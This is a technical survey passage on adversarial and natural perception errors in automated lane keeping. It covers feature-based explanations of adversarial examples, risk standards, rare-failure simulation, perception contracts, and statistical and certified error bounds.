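Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, looked for the cause in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number. If the correct label y is either +1 or −1, a feature is useful when

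average of y·f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0,

and it stays useful under attack when

average of [min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A feature that meets only the first condition is predictive but fragile. Ordinary training reinforces any feature that lowers the average error, including fragile ones.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues gave each training image a small adversarial perturbation that made an existing network assign it to another class, often one picked at random, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person, the whole dataset looked mislabelled. Yet a new network trained on it did well on ordinary, correctly labelled test images, so the perturbations must have contained information that helps tell the classes apart.

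The same mechanism could also produce natural errors. Suppose a camera's image processing leaves a faint bright fringe beside every painted line, and the network learns to rely on the fringe. An attacker could add fringes to make the network detect lines that aren't there. Even without an attacker, switching to a camera that leaves no fringe could make the network miss real lines.

### What newer tests found

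Recent experiments partly support this account. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (Crawford, Khanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether perturbations made for one network also changed the outputs of four others, which differed only in their random starting weights. Perturbations that manipulate real features of the data should affect all of them. Other perturbations, which Crawford and colleagues call adversarial bugs, exploit a blind spot in one network. Many of the perturbations made under small budgets were bugs, while those made under larger budgets mostly manipulated features.

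The two types also responded differently when the researchers flipped, cropped, rotated or recoloured the images. Ordinary PGD images kept their false label 95.1% of the time, while images designed not to transfer to other networks went back to the correct label 85.7% of the time. A moving car sees an object from a constantly changing viewpoint, so a fixed pattern that relied on a blind spot would probably stop working within a few frames. A patch that misleads a car for a second or more is therefore more likely to exploit features, which natural scenes can also contain. An attacker who can rewrite the pixels in every frame could use either blind spots or features.

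Crawford and colleagues repeated another 2019 experiment, in which Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove fragile features from the training data. Under attacks with a budget of 8 brightness steps, ordinary training on the cleaned data gave 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues conclude that the cleaned data still contained fragile features.

If fragile features also cause natural errors, a network adversarially trained to ignore them should correctly classify some images that an ordinary network gets wrong. In *Natural Jammers*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of network on 50,000 unaltered photographs. For one common design, the adversarially trained network was right and the ordinary one wrong on 2,140 images, or 4.3%. Blurring away the fine detail let the ordinary network recognise up to 31.8% of those images, which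 suggests that the detail had caused these errors.

That recovery is weaker evidence than it looks. The researchers had selected images that the ordinary network got wrong, so changing them could only raise its score, and some borderline cases would flip by chance. When they cropped 2% from the edge, about a third of the 2,140 images dropped out of the group and a similar number of others replaced them, as would happen if the images were borderline. The adversarially trained network also failed on 9,787 of the 11,927 images that the ordinary one got wrong, and on 5,002 that the ordinary one got right. By this measure, sensitivity to fragile features accounts for the 2,140 errors that the adversarially trained network avoided, roughly 18% of the ordinary network's total, and most natural errors have some other cause.

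A rival explanation separates the two kinds of error more sharply. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, start from the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons, so the features overlap. Few features are active at once in ordinary images, so they interfere with each other only slightly. An attacker can slightly activate many features, in a combination that ordinary scenes would hardly ever produce, so that the interference adds up enough to cause an error. In toy networks that represented 100 features with 20 units, adversarial training reduced the overlap. Gorton and Lewis have only indirect evidence for a full-sized image classifier.

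*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports that a network's robustness to natural image corruption can change without a similar change in its adversarial robustness. As the researchers narrowed a network's internal bottleneck, its accuracy on blurred, noisy and weather-affected images fell from 77.2% to 50.2%, while its adversarial robustness stayed low. But adversarial robustness was already low in the widest network and had little room to fall, so the result doesn't show that the two kinds of robustness have separate causes.

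### A scene met once in a billion miles

The argument for two categories is mainly about likelihood. Suppose an arrangement of shadow, tar and worn paint makes a lane-keeping system steer a car out of its lane, and cars encounter it by chance once in a billion miles. A driver who covers 12,000 miles a year would encounter it about once in 83,000 years. A fleet of a million such cars would encounter it 12 times a year, and if one encounter in ten ended in a crash, it would cause about one crash a year.

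If someone builds the same scene on a road that carries 20,000 cars a day, and 5% of them use the system, the scene affects 1,000 cars a day. The whole fleet would take 83 years to meet the scene that many times by chance. A victim who commutes along that road is almost certain to meet it.

Natural hazards also concentrate in particular places. A badly repaired junction may be one in a million, but the people who live beside it drive through it every day. Test drives and customers' everyday driving can reveal the junction because it already exists, whereas they can't reveal an attacker's scene until someone builds it.

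An attacker can also find rare errors without relying on luck. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on an artificial dataset that failed on fewer than one in 100 million random inputs. An attacker could still find its errors reliably.

### Why backups and failure rates offer less protection

Engineers often add a second detector and multiply the two failure rates to estimate how often both will fail together. If each detector misjudges the lane's position by a dangerous amount on one mile in 10,000, and the failures are independent, both fail on the same mile once in 100 million miles.

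Under attack, the errors of two detectors are no longer independent. Patches designed for one version of OpenPilot's lane detector worked on other versions 63% of the time on average. With two such detectors, a patch that fools the first would fool the second about 6,300 times as often as expected if their errors were independent. Ilyas and colleagues attribute this kind of transfer to separately trained networks learning similar fragile features from similar data. By the same reasoning, a second network trained with a different random seed may stop an attack that relies on a blind spot, but probably not one that relies on shared features. An attacker who knows both networks can also design a pattern to fool both.

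Natural failures can also be correlated, since low sun can dazzle two cameras at once. Engineers can estimate how often that happens from recorded drives and correct the calculation, but they can't use recordings to estimate how often a future attacker will target both detectors.

Acceptance criteria have the same weakness. In ISO 21448, as Czarnecki and Kuwajima describe it, engineers rate how severe a hazard is, how often the car is exposed to it and how controllable it is, then estimate its likelihood and compare the risk with criteria set in advance. Their own method turns these criteria into upper limits on how often each hazardous error pattern may occur. Test driving can support such a limit for natural errors, but 300 million miles without a failure provide no evidence about attacks if nobody attacked the cars. The rate of errors caused by attacks could be zero for years and then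 jump the week someone publishes a printable adversarial pattern.

### What a realistic attacker would do

Gilmer and colleagues make a different criticism of research on defences. Most of the papers they surveyed assume that an attacker receives a random image and may alter it only slightly. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system in which an attacker would need the altered image to be indistinguishable from the original, and found no convincing example. Real attackers usually have more freedom. For example, a spammer can write any message that carries the advertisement, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can put a bag over it or knock it down. Knocking it down works in any light, from any angle and against every network. Signs also blow over in the wind, so a car that copes with missing signs is protected against some attacks as well.

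The same test applies to lane keeping. Judging by the 36 m white lines in Sato and colleagues' simulations, an attacker with paint and no knowledge of machine learning could expect to succeed about half the time. The optimised patch succeeded more often and looks like a road repair, but not every attacker would need those advantages.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and waits for an input that the system already gets wrong. For example, an attacker could drive the same model of car as the victim's until it drifts, note the place and lure the victim there. The attacker would be deliberately exploiting a natural error. Many defences make this attack easier because they make a network slightly less accurate on ordinary images.

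One of the paper's authors, Ian Goodfellow, disagrees with part of this argument. In his view, how many errors exist matters less for security than whether an attacker can find them easily, repeat them and use them against many models. The right balance then depends on how often attackers are present. If a defence raises the ordinary error rate by a, and lowers the error rate under attack by b, it reduces the total number of errors only when the share of inputs under attack exceeds

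a / (a + b).

For one published defence, this break-even share was 7.1%. Attackers are unlikely to be present on 7% of car journeys, so the defence would probably cause more errors than it prevents. But the formula gives every error equal weight. With a = 1 point and b = 50 points, the break-even share is about 2%. If an error under attack does 1,000 times as much harm as an ordinary one, the share falls to about 0.002%.

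### How the standards divide the problem

The automotive standards separate deliberate from natural errors mainly by intent. ISO 21448 covers hazards caused by shortcomings in a system's specification or performance, even when nothing has broken. It includes foreseeable misuse but leaves cybersecurity threats to other standards. ISO/PAS 8800 adds guidance for learned components, including their robustness and ability to generalise. For cybersecurity, ISO/SAE 21434 sets out how to analyse threats, and UN Regulation No. 155 requires manufacturers to manage risks before they can get a vehicle approved.

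A road patch is hard to classify under this division because it is a deliberate attack, but the attacker never touches the car's electronics or software. Abrecht and colleagues still placed an adversarial patch in the safety standard's chain of causes.

In *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) ran a safety analysis and a security analysis on the same weaknesses of camera-based perception. The safety analysis rated severity, exposure and controllability. The security analysis replaced exposure with feasibility, which is how easily someone could carry out the attack.

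| Weakness | Hazard in the safety analysis | Threat in the security analysis | Feasibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor generalisation | The car misses objects in unfamiliar conditions | Someone places an unfamiliar object in front of the car | Medium |
| Slow processing | The car brakes or steers too late | Flickering lights or rapid scene changes delay perception | Medium |
| Implausible outputs | A false obstacle triggers a wrong manoeuvre | Someone adds an object that makes no sense in the scene | Low |
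| Poor robustness | A crafted input causes a crash or missed detection | A sticker makes a vehicle look like empty road | Medium |

The two analyses overlap more than the standards do. The safety analysis includes a crafted input among its hazards, and the security analysis includes an unfamiliar object, the classic natural failure, among its threats. They differ mainly in how they estimate likelihood. Pavlitska and colleagues acknowledge that the ratings are their own judgements, so the table is better evidence of the overlap than of the size of any risk.

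### Whether remedies carry over

If deliberate and natural errors have the same cause, a remedy for one should help with the other, and for random noise and blur it does. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved average accuracy across 15 kinds of image corruption, and that training with random noise moderately improved robustness to attack. They also tested several published defences that later work had broken, and none improved accuracy in noise. Testing in noise is therefore an easy way to expose a defence that only appears to work.

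Adversarial training and training with noise can make networks less accurate in low contrast and fog. Under the most severe loss of contrast, an adversarially trained network was right 55.3% of the time, compared with 85.7% for an ordinary one. Training with noise raised an ImageNet classifier's average accuracy from 45.0% to 52.6%, but lowered its accuracy in fog from 60.0% to 54.0%.

This plausibly matters for lane detection because adversarial training teaches a network to ignore any change smaller than the perturbation budget. In clear weather, a painted line may be 100 brightness steps lighter than the asphalt, far above a budget of 8. In thick fog the difference may shrink to 8 steps, and the line becomes a fragile feature because the network has learned to ignore differences of that size.

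*Suppress and Diversify* (2026) distinguishes adversarial perturbations, which are usually fine-grained noise that means nothing to a person, from fog and blur, which form patterns across the whole image that change what it seems to show.

LanEvil++ provides the most direct evidence for lane detection. Zhang and colleagues trained two of their lane detectors with PGD adversarial training and several other common methods, such as masking parts of the training images or blending images together. Each method improved accuracy on natural illusions by less than 1.5 points, and the average gain was 1.24 points. The illusions had lowered these two detectors' accuracy by 4.9 points on average, so the usual methods recovered about a quarter of the loss. The researchers' own training method did better. They also tested it against weather, blur and sensor faults, but not against optimised attacks, so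 whether it protects against a road patch is unknown.

Adversarial training may do more in other settings. *On the Effects of Adversarial Perturbations on Distribution Robustness* (2026) notes that earlier work found a trade-off between resisting attacks and coping with changed conditions, but identifies cases in which adversarial perturbations improve both. Lambertenghi and colleagues' steering network drove much better in simulated fog after training on various artificial perturbations. These were plainly visible and not optimised against the network, which may be why the training helped. Engineers can't yet assume that a gain against attacks will carry over to natural scenes, or the reverse, without testing both.

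### Choosing a classification

Engineers who decide what the whole vehicle must withstand can classify errors by their effect, whether or not someone caused them deliberately. A limit such as "no offset error above 0.7 m for more than two seconds" applies equally to errors caused by an adversarial patch, a shadow or a mislabelled seam, and to errors whose cause nobody has thought of yet.

Repairing a network requires knowing what caused the error, and the split between deliberate and natural errors is too coarse for that. Abrecht and colleagues point out that the same wrong output can need different remedies depending on its cause. Wrong labels need correcting, while a shortage of bends in the training data requires more images of bends, although both errors are natural. A deliberate patch that exploits the network's tendency to follow tar seams may need much the same training images to fix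 as the seams themselves.

How much evidence is enough before release depends on how likely an error is, and intent greatly affects how engineers estimate that likelihood. They can measure the rate of natural errors, but for attacks they have to estimate what an attacker would need to know, spend and risk. If someone lures a driver to a junction where the car already drifts, the failure belongs in both analyses. Engineers can use mileage data to show how often cars fail there by chance, but not how often someone will send a victim there.

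## Finding and bounding large errors before release

Before a car goes on sale, its engineers can search for dangerous perception errors, work out how rare such errors must be, or try to prove that the car stays safe. A search can reveal a weakness by finding a crash, but finding none is only weak evidence that the car is safe. A safety proof rules out crashes as long as perception errors stay within a stated bound, and the main difficulty is establishing that bound.

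### Searching for rare failures

Czarnecki and Kuwajima divide automated searches in simulation by their goal: finding any failure, finding the most likely failure, or estimating how probable failure is. Sadeghi and colleagues (2023) used a closed-loop search to look for failures, and Hanselmann and colleagues (2025) searched for them on recorded scenes. Neither group estimated how probable the failures were.

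Estimating the probability of a crash by simulation is difficult because crashes are rare. *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling* (Innes and Ramamoorthy, 2022) gives the example of a detector that is right in 99% of images and causes a crash only if it misses an obstacle for a full second. At 20 images a second, with independent misses, the probability of missing the obstacle in all 20 is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, so engineers would have to run about 10⁴⁰ simulations to expect one crash.

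Innes and Ramamoorthy first replace the detector with a perception error model, so the simulator doesn't need to produce realistic images. The model is a small network that predicts how likely the detector is to report an obstacle, given the obstacle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. They trained it on the output of a real detector, YOLOv3, for 37,498 obstacles in photographs of real streets.

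The second step is importance sampling. The simulation makes misses more common than they really are, and the calculation corrects for this afterwards by giving each crash a weight:

P(crash) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(τ_i) / q(τ_i), summed over the runs that crash.

Here N is the number of runs, p(τ_i) is the probability of run i under the error model, and q(τ_i) is its probability under the altered miss rates. A crash that the altered rates make 1,000 times as likely counts as one thousandth of a crash.

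The method works well only if the altered rates produce the kinds of crash most likely in reality. Innes and Ramamoorthy adjusted the rates over ten stages of 100 runs, each time moving them towards the rates seen in the least safe runs of the previous stage. The altered detector ended up working almost normally at long range but missing the car ahead more often at close range, where a miss is dangerous.

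The tests used the CARLA simulator, with a car travelling at 70 km/h, 15 m behind another that brakes abruptly. The estimates in the table are averages over ten repetitions.

| Sampling method | Crashes | Estimated probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Plain simulation | 0 of 10,000 | 0 |
| Detection rate fixed at 50% | 77 of 100 | 2.6 × 10⁻⁴⁸ |
| Adaptive sampling | 52 of 100 | 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ |

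The standard error of the adaptive estimate was 76% of its value. Plain simulation would need about 3 × 10¹⁴ runs to match that rough precision, whereas the ten repetitions of the adaptive method took about 12,000 runs in total. If the estimate is right, the adaptive method is almost 30 billion times as efficient.

The 50% method's standard error was only 18% of its estimate, yet that estimate was about 10³³ times smaller than the adaptive one. The method produced many crashes, but hardly any of the likelier kind. Adaptive sampling could also have missed a likelier kind of crash, and its standard error would not rule this out.

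The estimate assumes that misses are independent once the obstacle's properties are known, and this assumption is the first to fail. In the 20-image example, if each miss had a 90% chance of continuing into the next image, the probability of a full second of misses would be about 0.0014 instead of 10⁻⁴⁰. The estimate therefore can't be trusted even in familiar conditions. It is even less reliable in a new environment because the model leaves out weather, time of day and reflections, as Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge. The model also leaves out attackers. The crashes are still useful because engineers can replay the same sequences of misses to test changes to the braking software.

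### Working back from a crash to a requirement

Engineers can calculate an acceptable failure rate for a system instead of estimating its actual one. Czarnecki and Kuwajima propose MoSAFE (Model-based SOTIF Analysis of Failures and Errors) for this, using the hazardous error patterns from their STEAM model. The analysis starts with dangerous behaviour by the vehicle and works backwards through the software, identifying the input errors at each component that could cause it. It stops at the learned component, where it produces a limit on how often each error pattern may occur.

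The limit comes from splitting the crash probability into three factors:

P(crash) = P(situation) × P(error pattern in that situation) × P(crash given both).

Suppose engineers accept one crash per 100 million km from failing to detect a stopped vehicle, and a car approaches a stopped vehicle every 10 km. If they cautiously assume that the error pattern always causes a crash, they can allow it in at most one in 10 million approaches.

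Czarnecki and Kuwajima tested the method on WISE-ADS, a real automated-driving system, by making its detector miss a stopped vehicle in a detailed simulator. Their simplified model predicted that the car could safely handle 7 frames with no output from the tracker. The tracker keeps reporting an object for 9 frames after the last detection, so 16 missed detections in a row should be safe.

In the simulator, 23 missed frames caused no collisions in 100 runs, 24 caused collisions in 17% of runs, and 27 caused them in every run. The model was too cautious mainly because it assumed that the car would accelerate as hard as possible during the missed frames. All 500 runs took 7.5 hours on one desktop computer. Czarnecki and Kuwajima estimate that, without the model to identify the worst moment for the misses, the search would have needed orders of magnitude more.

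They conclude that engineers should limit the probability of 24 or more misses within any 56 consecutive frames, which is how long the car normally takes to stop. This requirement removes the model's safety margin. The evidence that 23 misses are safe is 100 runs without a collision, which is consistent with a collision rate of up to about 3%. A limit based on the model's 16 frames would be safer, though harder for the detector to meet.

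The requirement still applies in new surroundings and under attack, because it concerns the errors, whatever their cause. It would need recalculating if the car's braking changed, for example on ice. Evidence that a detector meets the requirement comes from tests in particular conditions, so it doesn't apply to new surroundings or attacks.

MoSAFE also relies on outputs that people can interpret, such as the distance to the car ahead. If one large network does most of the driving, engineers have no such output to set a limit on. Czarnecki and Kuwajima left sideways behaviour to future work. For lane keeping, engineers could use the simple steering model to set a first requirement, such as a limit on how often the estimated offset is wrong by more than 1.16 m to the same side for a full second.

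### Linking test results to a crash rate

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) found that existing safety cases didn't explain how a detector's test results relate to the vehicle's crash rate. The paper's template, the Integration Safety Case for Perception (ISCaP), links the two with a chain of probabilities. The paper illustrates the template with PointPillars, a detector that finds objects in lidar data.

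In this example, the automated car again approaches a stopped car, travelling at up to 40 km/h and processing 10 frames a second. At the worst moment, a 0.48-second interruption in braking, or 5 frames, is enough to cause a crash. The tracker compensates for another 9 missed frames, so a crash requires at least 14 misses during an approach of up to 55 frames.

Salay and colleagues measured how often the detector missed the car ahead in single frames, and added a margin to obtain an upper bound at 99% confidence. If p is the bound for one frame and misses are independent, the probability of at least 14 misses is

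Σ C(55, k) pᵏ (1 − p)⁵⁵⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 55,

where C(55, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of 55.

| Scene | Test frames | Measured miss rate | Upper bound per frame | Bound on 14 or more misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,479 | 5.2% | 6.7% | 0.0000115 |
| Crowded | 67 | 4.5% | 11.0% | 0.00206 |

Weighting the two scenes by how often they occur gives a bound of about one crash per 10,000 approaches. Salay and colleagues assume one approach every 500 m, which makes the bound 2.2 × 10⁻⁷ per frame. This would permit a crash every 5,000 km, far too many for a car sold to the public.

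The detector missed fewer cars in crowded scenes, but these scenes account for 89% of the bound because 67 frames are too few to estimate their miss rate precisely. If more test frames lowered the bound for crowded scenes to that for ordinary scenes, the total would fall to about one crash per 43,000 km. Engineers can use this calculation, unlike an overall detection score, to decide where to collect more data.

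The assumption that errors are independent is again the first to fail. Salay and colleagues point out that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once is likely to keep missing it. Suppose the detector always missed 5% of cars and never missed the rest. Its miss rate per frame would be about the same as measured, but on the template's cautious assumption the automated car would crash on one approach in 20. An attacker who hid a parked car from the detector would create the same kind of lasting error.

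The test data came from summer daytime driving in clear weather in a small city. Engineers could keep the structure of the argument in a new environment but would have to measure the miss rates again.

### Proving a vehicle safe with a perception contract

A perception contract specifies which outputs the perception system may produce in each true state of the vehicle. As Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, define it, a contract has to meet two conditions. Let R be a set of safe states, such as all positions inside the lane, and let M(x) be the set of outputs that the contract permits in state x. With f, g, h and s standing for the car's motion, controller, perception software and camera, as before, the conditions are:

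- **Conformance:** h(s(x, c)) is in M(x) for every state x in R and all conditions c that the contract covers.
- **Correctness:** f(x, g(z)) is in R for every state x in R and every output z in M(x).

Conformance means that the real perception system produces only outputs in the permitted set. Correctness means that if the car is in a safe state, any permitted output keeps it in a safe state for one more time step. If both conditions hold and the car starts in R, the set of safe states, it stays in R forever.

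The simple steering model gives a small example. With an exact heading estimate, the car's offset changes from y to y − KŷΔt in one time step, where ŷ is the estimated offset. To stay within a threshold D on both sides, the estimate must satisfy

(y − D)/(KΔt) ≤ ŷ ≤ (y + D)/(KΔt).

With K = 1 per second, Δt = 0.1 seconds and the highway threshold of 0.735 m, this contract permits any estimate within 7.35 m of the truth when the car is in the lane centre. When the car is 0.7 m right of centre, the estimate may be no further left than 0.35 m left of centre. At the threshold, 0.735 m right of centre, the only requirement is that the estimate does not place the car left of centre.

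The permitted error therefore depends on the car's position and on the direction of the error, which a single limit can't express. The stuck estimate of "0.3 m right of centre" satisfies this contract only until the car is 0.705 m to the left. A real contract would have to be much tighter, because this one assumes that the wheels can turn instantly to any angle.

### A contract for LaneNet

Hsieh and colleagues built a contract of this kind, which they call an approximate abstraction, for the LaneNet detector and their simulated electric cart. They covered offsets of up to 1.2 m and headings of up to 15° on either side, and divided these states into 40, 80 or 160 cells. For each cell they took three steps:

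1. They ran LaneNet on simulated images and fitted a linear formula that predicts its average output from the true offset and heading. This captures any consistent bias.
2. They used an optimiser to find the smallest departure from that average that could make the cart break the safety condition.
3. They permitted all outputs closer to the average than that.

The safety condition determines the size of the permitted set, so LaneNet's actual errors do not affect it. Deriving the set this way guarantees correctness, which the researchers confirmed by checking the controller's code with CBMC, a program that searches for inputs that violate a stated condition. The whole calculation took 5 to 23 minutes, depending on the number of cells.

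They could not prove conformance without an exact model of the camera and network, so they measured it instead. The precision of a cell is the share of LaneNet's outputs, over randomly chosen states and conditions, that fall within the permitted set. With N test images and a measured precision p̂, the true precision p satisfies

p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ) / 2N)

with probability at least 1 − δ. They used at least 300 images per cell, so with 90% probability the true precision is at most 0.062 below the measured figure. Several of the 160 cells had a measured precision above 90%.

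Even a perfect score on 300 images would establish only that precision is at least about 94%. The 90% probability applies to each cell separately. To have 90% confidence in all 160 cells at once, the margin would have to grow from 0.062 to 0.111. Reducing the margin to 0.001 for a single cell would take about 1.15 million images under this formula. About 2,300 would be enough if LaneNet stayed within the permitted set in all of them.

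Hsieh and colleagues stress that precision is not the probability that the cart is safe. The test images came from a uniform mix of simulated states and conditions, while a real drive has a different mix. One output outside the permitted set also doesn't necessarily cause a departure, because the cart may recover at the next step. At ten steps a second, a precision of 95% would mean a violation every two seconds on average, but precision doesn't show whether violations are scattered or consecutive.

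*Refining Perception Contracts* (2023), a study of automated aircraft landing, also requires only partial conformance. In its algorithm, engineers choose the share of outputs the contract must cover, the acceptable gap between measured and true coverage, and the confidence they want. These choices make the uncertainty explicit, but the result applies only to the distribution of states and conditions the engineers sampled.

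### Why the fit was worst near the lane centre

Precision was lowest in the cells around the lane centre, where the cart was safest, because Hsieh and colleagues had first required that the cart's tracking error, which combines its offset and heading, never increase. When the cart is centred and straight, its tracking error is zero, so any estimate that makes it steer increases the error. The set of permitted estimates shrinks to almost nothing, and where LaneNet has a bias, the set may be empty. Precision is then zero even if the estimate is only a few centimetres out.

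They then relaxed the condition to require only that the combined error stay below 1.27. Since the offset is part of that total, this keeps the cart within 1.27 m of the centre, well short of the lane line at 2 m. The low-precision cells near the centre disappeared, which suggests that they reflected an overly strict safety condition rather than a dangerous weakness in LaneNet. The remaining ones were in corners of the grid where offset and heading were both extreme, which the researchers describe as the truly unsafe states.

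Conformance is the first condition to fail in a new environment. Hsieh and colleagues tested roads with two, four and six lanes, in daylight and at dawn. Precision was higher when they tested only two-lane roads, which suggests that a wider range of conditions would lower it. An adversarial perturbation also breaks conformance, by pushing the output outside the permitted set. In both cases the proof of correctness is still valid, but it doesn't apply to the real car without conformance.

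### Filling the gaps between samples

Testing a learned perception system at individual states does not show how large its errors are between them. In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (2020), Dean, Matni, Recht and Ye study a vehicle that moves according to known linear equations and uses a learned system to estimate part of its state from camera images. They assume that both the images and the system's output change smoothly as the vehicle moves. Sampling the states densely enough then gives a bound on the error between samples, and they design a controller that keeps the vehicle safe under that bound.

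A simplified version of the argument shows why both assumptions matter. If the error changes by at most L for each metre the car moves, and is at most ε₀ at every sampled position, then at a distance r from the nearest sample it is at most

ε₀ + Lr.

For example, suppose engineers sample the car's sideways position every 20 cm and never measure an error above 0.10 m. Every position is within 0.10 m of a sample, so if L = 0.5, the error is at most 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.15 m everywhere. In the simple steering model, a car that starts in the centre of its lane then stays within 0.15 m of the centre, which keeps it inside the lane even on a local road.

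The smoothness assumption is the first to fail. When a detector switches from a painted line to a tar seam, its estimate may jump by a metre while the car moves a centimetre. L would then be about 100, and the same 20 cm spacing would allow an error of 10 m. Engineers can't confirm L by sampling alone, because the jump may lie between two samples.

The number of samples also grows quickly as engineers add quantities. Fifty values each of offset, heading and road curvature make 125,000 combinations for a single weather condition. The bound applies only to the surroundings in which the engineers took the samples, so fog or a patch on the road can invalidate it. Miao and colleagues name the linear vehicle model as a further simplification. A real car does not respond linearly to steering, especially in sharp manoeuvres.

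### Statistical bounds from calibration drives

Conformal prediction gives a bound without assuming that errors are smooth or follow a bell curve. Engineers record the largest error in each of N calibration drives and sort these errors from smallest to largest. To cover a new drive with probability at least 1 − α, they take the error at position

⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉,

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 1,500 drives and α = 0.05, the bound is the 1,426th smallest error.

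The method requires the drives to be exchangeable, meaning that swapping the new drive with any calibration drive would not change the probabilities. It also needs a lot of data for rare failures. For the bound to fail in at most one drive in a million, engineers need at least 999,999 calibration drives, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list.

A single bound on perception error for the whole drive has to cover the places where the error is largest, so it is looser than necessary elsewhere. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (Geng, Waite and colleagues, 2025) divides the vehicle's possible states into regions and calculates a separate bound for each. It then uses reachability analysis to calculate a set guaranteed to contain every state the vehicle could reach if the bounds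 hold. Tighter bounds make this set smaller and therefore less likely to include unsafe states.

They tested this on Mountain Car, a standard simulated problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to climb a hill. A network estimated the car's position from blurred images. The track is 1.8 units long, and each analysis covered 90 time steps.

| Type of bound | Sum of set widths | Widest set | Calculation time | Test drives within the bounds |
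|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two regions | 9.85 | 0.456 | 116 hours | 95.1% |
| Four regions | 5.27 | 0.168 | 107 hours | 95.4% |
| Seven regions | 4.36 | 0.115 | 256 hours | 95.2% |
| Separate bound for each time step | 5.51 | 0.177 | 48 hours | 94.2% |

With seven regions, the sets were 21% narrower in total than those from the best version of the older method, which varies the bound by time step, but with two regions they were much wider. However, the calculation took almost 11 days, even for a toy problem with two state variables. Geng and colleagues also tested their method on a one-tenth-scale model racing car with lidar and again obtained smaller sets than the older method.

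A guarantee that covers 95% of drives is far too weak for a car on sale, because one drive in 20 could exceed the bound. The assumption of exchangeability is the first to fail, as soon as conditions change. Geng and colleagues describe their blurred images as a realistic shift from the training data, but the calibration drives contained the same blur as the test drives. The experiment shows that the method can bound a network's errors in conditions it wasn't trained on, provided that engineers calibrate in those conditions. An attacked drive is not exchangeable with ordinary drives, so the guarantee doesn't cover it.

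### Certified bounds against perturbations

Only certified robustness directly addresses adversarial attacks. A certificate is a proven bound on how much any perturbation up to a given size can change a network's output.

One way to calculate a certificate is to pass a range of values through the network instead of a single image, and work out the widest possible range after each layer. The resulting bound is often larger than necessary, because the extremes of different values may never occur together. Even an ideal certificate can't give a bound smaller than the error from the strongest attack. In the earlier linear example, changing every colour value by one brightness step shifted the estimated offset by 0.75 m. This exceeds the 0.735 m highway threshold, so no calculation could certify that network to stay within it, and engineers would first have to retrain the network to be less sensitive.

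Randomised smoothing suits larger networks because it only uses their outputs. It runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. If the noise has standard deviation σ and the true share of copies with that answer is p, no perturbation of length less than

σ Φ⁻¹(p)

can change the smoothed answer. Length here means the same as distance in Ford and colleagues' formula. For σ = 0.5, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and p = 0.999, the certified length is 1.55.

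A perturbation of length 1.55, spread evenly over a 224 by 224 pixel colour image, changes each value by about one brightness step. Changing a single pixel from black to white exceeds this, with a length of 1.73. A certificate of this size therefore covers faint digital noise but not a dirty road patch, and obtaining it requires adding noise that would hide much of the road. The certificate also applies to classifiers, whereas lane keeping needs bounds on numerical outputs.

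Certifying a whole vehicle is harder, because the calculation has to cover the image, the network and the car's motion over many steps. In 2022, the largest images Hsieh and colleagues knew of in such a proof were black-and-white and 16 by 16 pixels, or 256 values, while LaneNet takes colour images with 393,216 values. In 2025, Geng and colleagues still described pixel-level closed-loop verification as difficult to scale, so they bounded the network's output error instead.

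A limit on brightness changes also fits driving poorly. If a white line moves sideways by a few pixels, some colour values change by 100 steps or more, although nothing unusual has happened. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (2025) describes a method that covers movements of objects in the scene instead. It calculates limits on each pixel's value for a given set of movements, then uses them to bound the controller's outputs and the states the vehicle can reach. This is closer to what a moving camera records, but the method needs a formula for the camera's image from each state, which is rarely available for real roads.

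A certificate assumes that the perturbation stays within the certified set, and this assumption is the first to break. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who prints a visible patch or changes the scene in a way the formula leaves out. A certificate for a daylight image also does not apply to the same road in fog, so engineers would have to calculate another. Even when a certificate applies, it limits only how much the output can change, not how wrong it was to begin with. A network that follows a tar seam instead of the lane line could have an excellent certificate and still steer the car out of its lane.

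## Detecting and containing large errors while driving

Neither checks before release nor training against attacks, as in Dinashi's steering predictor, can remove every large error. A car therefore also needs to detect such errors as they happen and limit the damage.

### Acting on the riskiest plausible state

A perception contract lists the outputs that perception may produce in each true state. A moving car knows the output but not the state, so Miao and colleagues use the contract in reverse. For an output y, they calculate

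M⁻¹(y) = {x : y is in M(x)},

which is the set of true states that could have produced it. The controller then acts as if the car were in the riskiest of those states. For example, if a reported gap of 30 m in fog could mean anything from 22 m to 35 m, the car brakes for 22 m. The paper reached the preprint server arXiv in September 2026, but a copy was already online in 2024, so the work is older than its date suggests.

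They estimated the set with a Bayesian neural network, whose weights vary randomly so that repeated runs give a range of answers. They trained it on about 5,000 pairs of true states and perception outputs from three hours of simulated driving. Their risk score rises as the car gets closer to the lane edge or the vehicle ahead, and as it points further away from the lane's direction.

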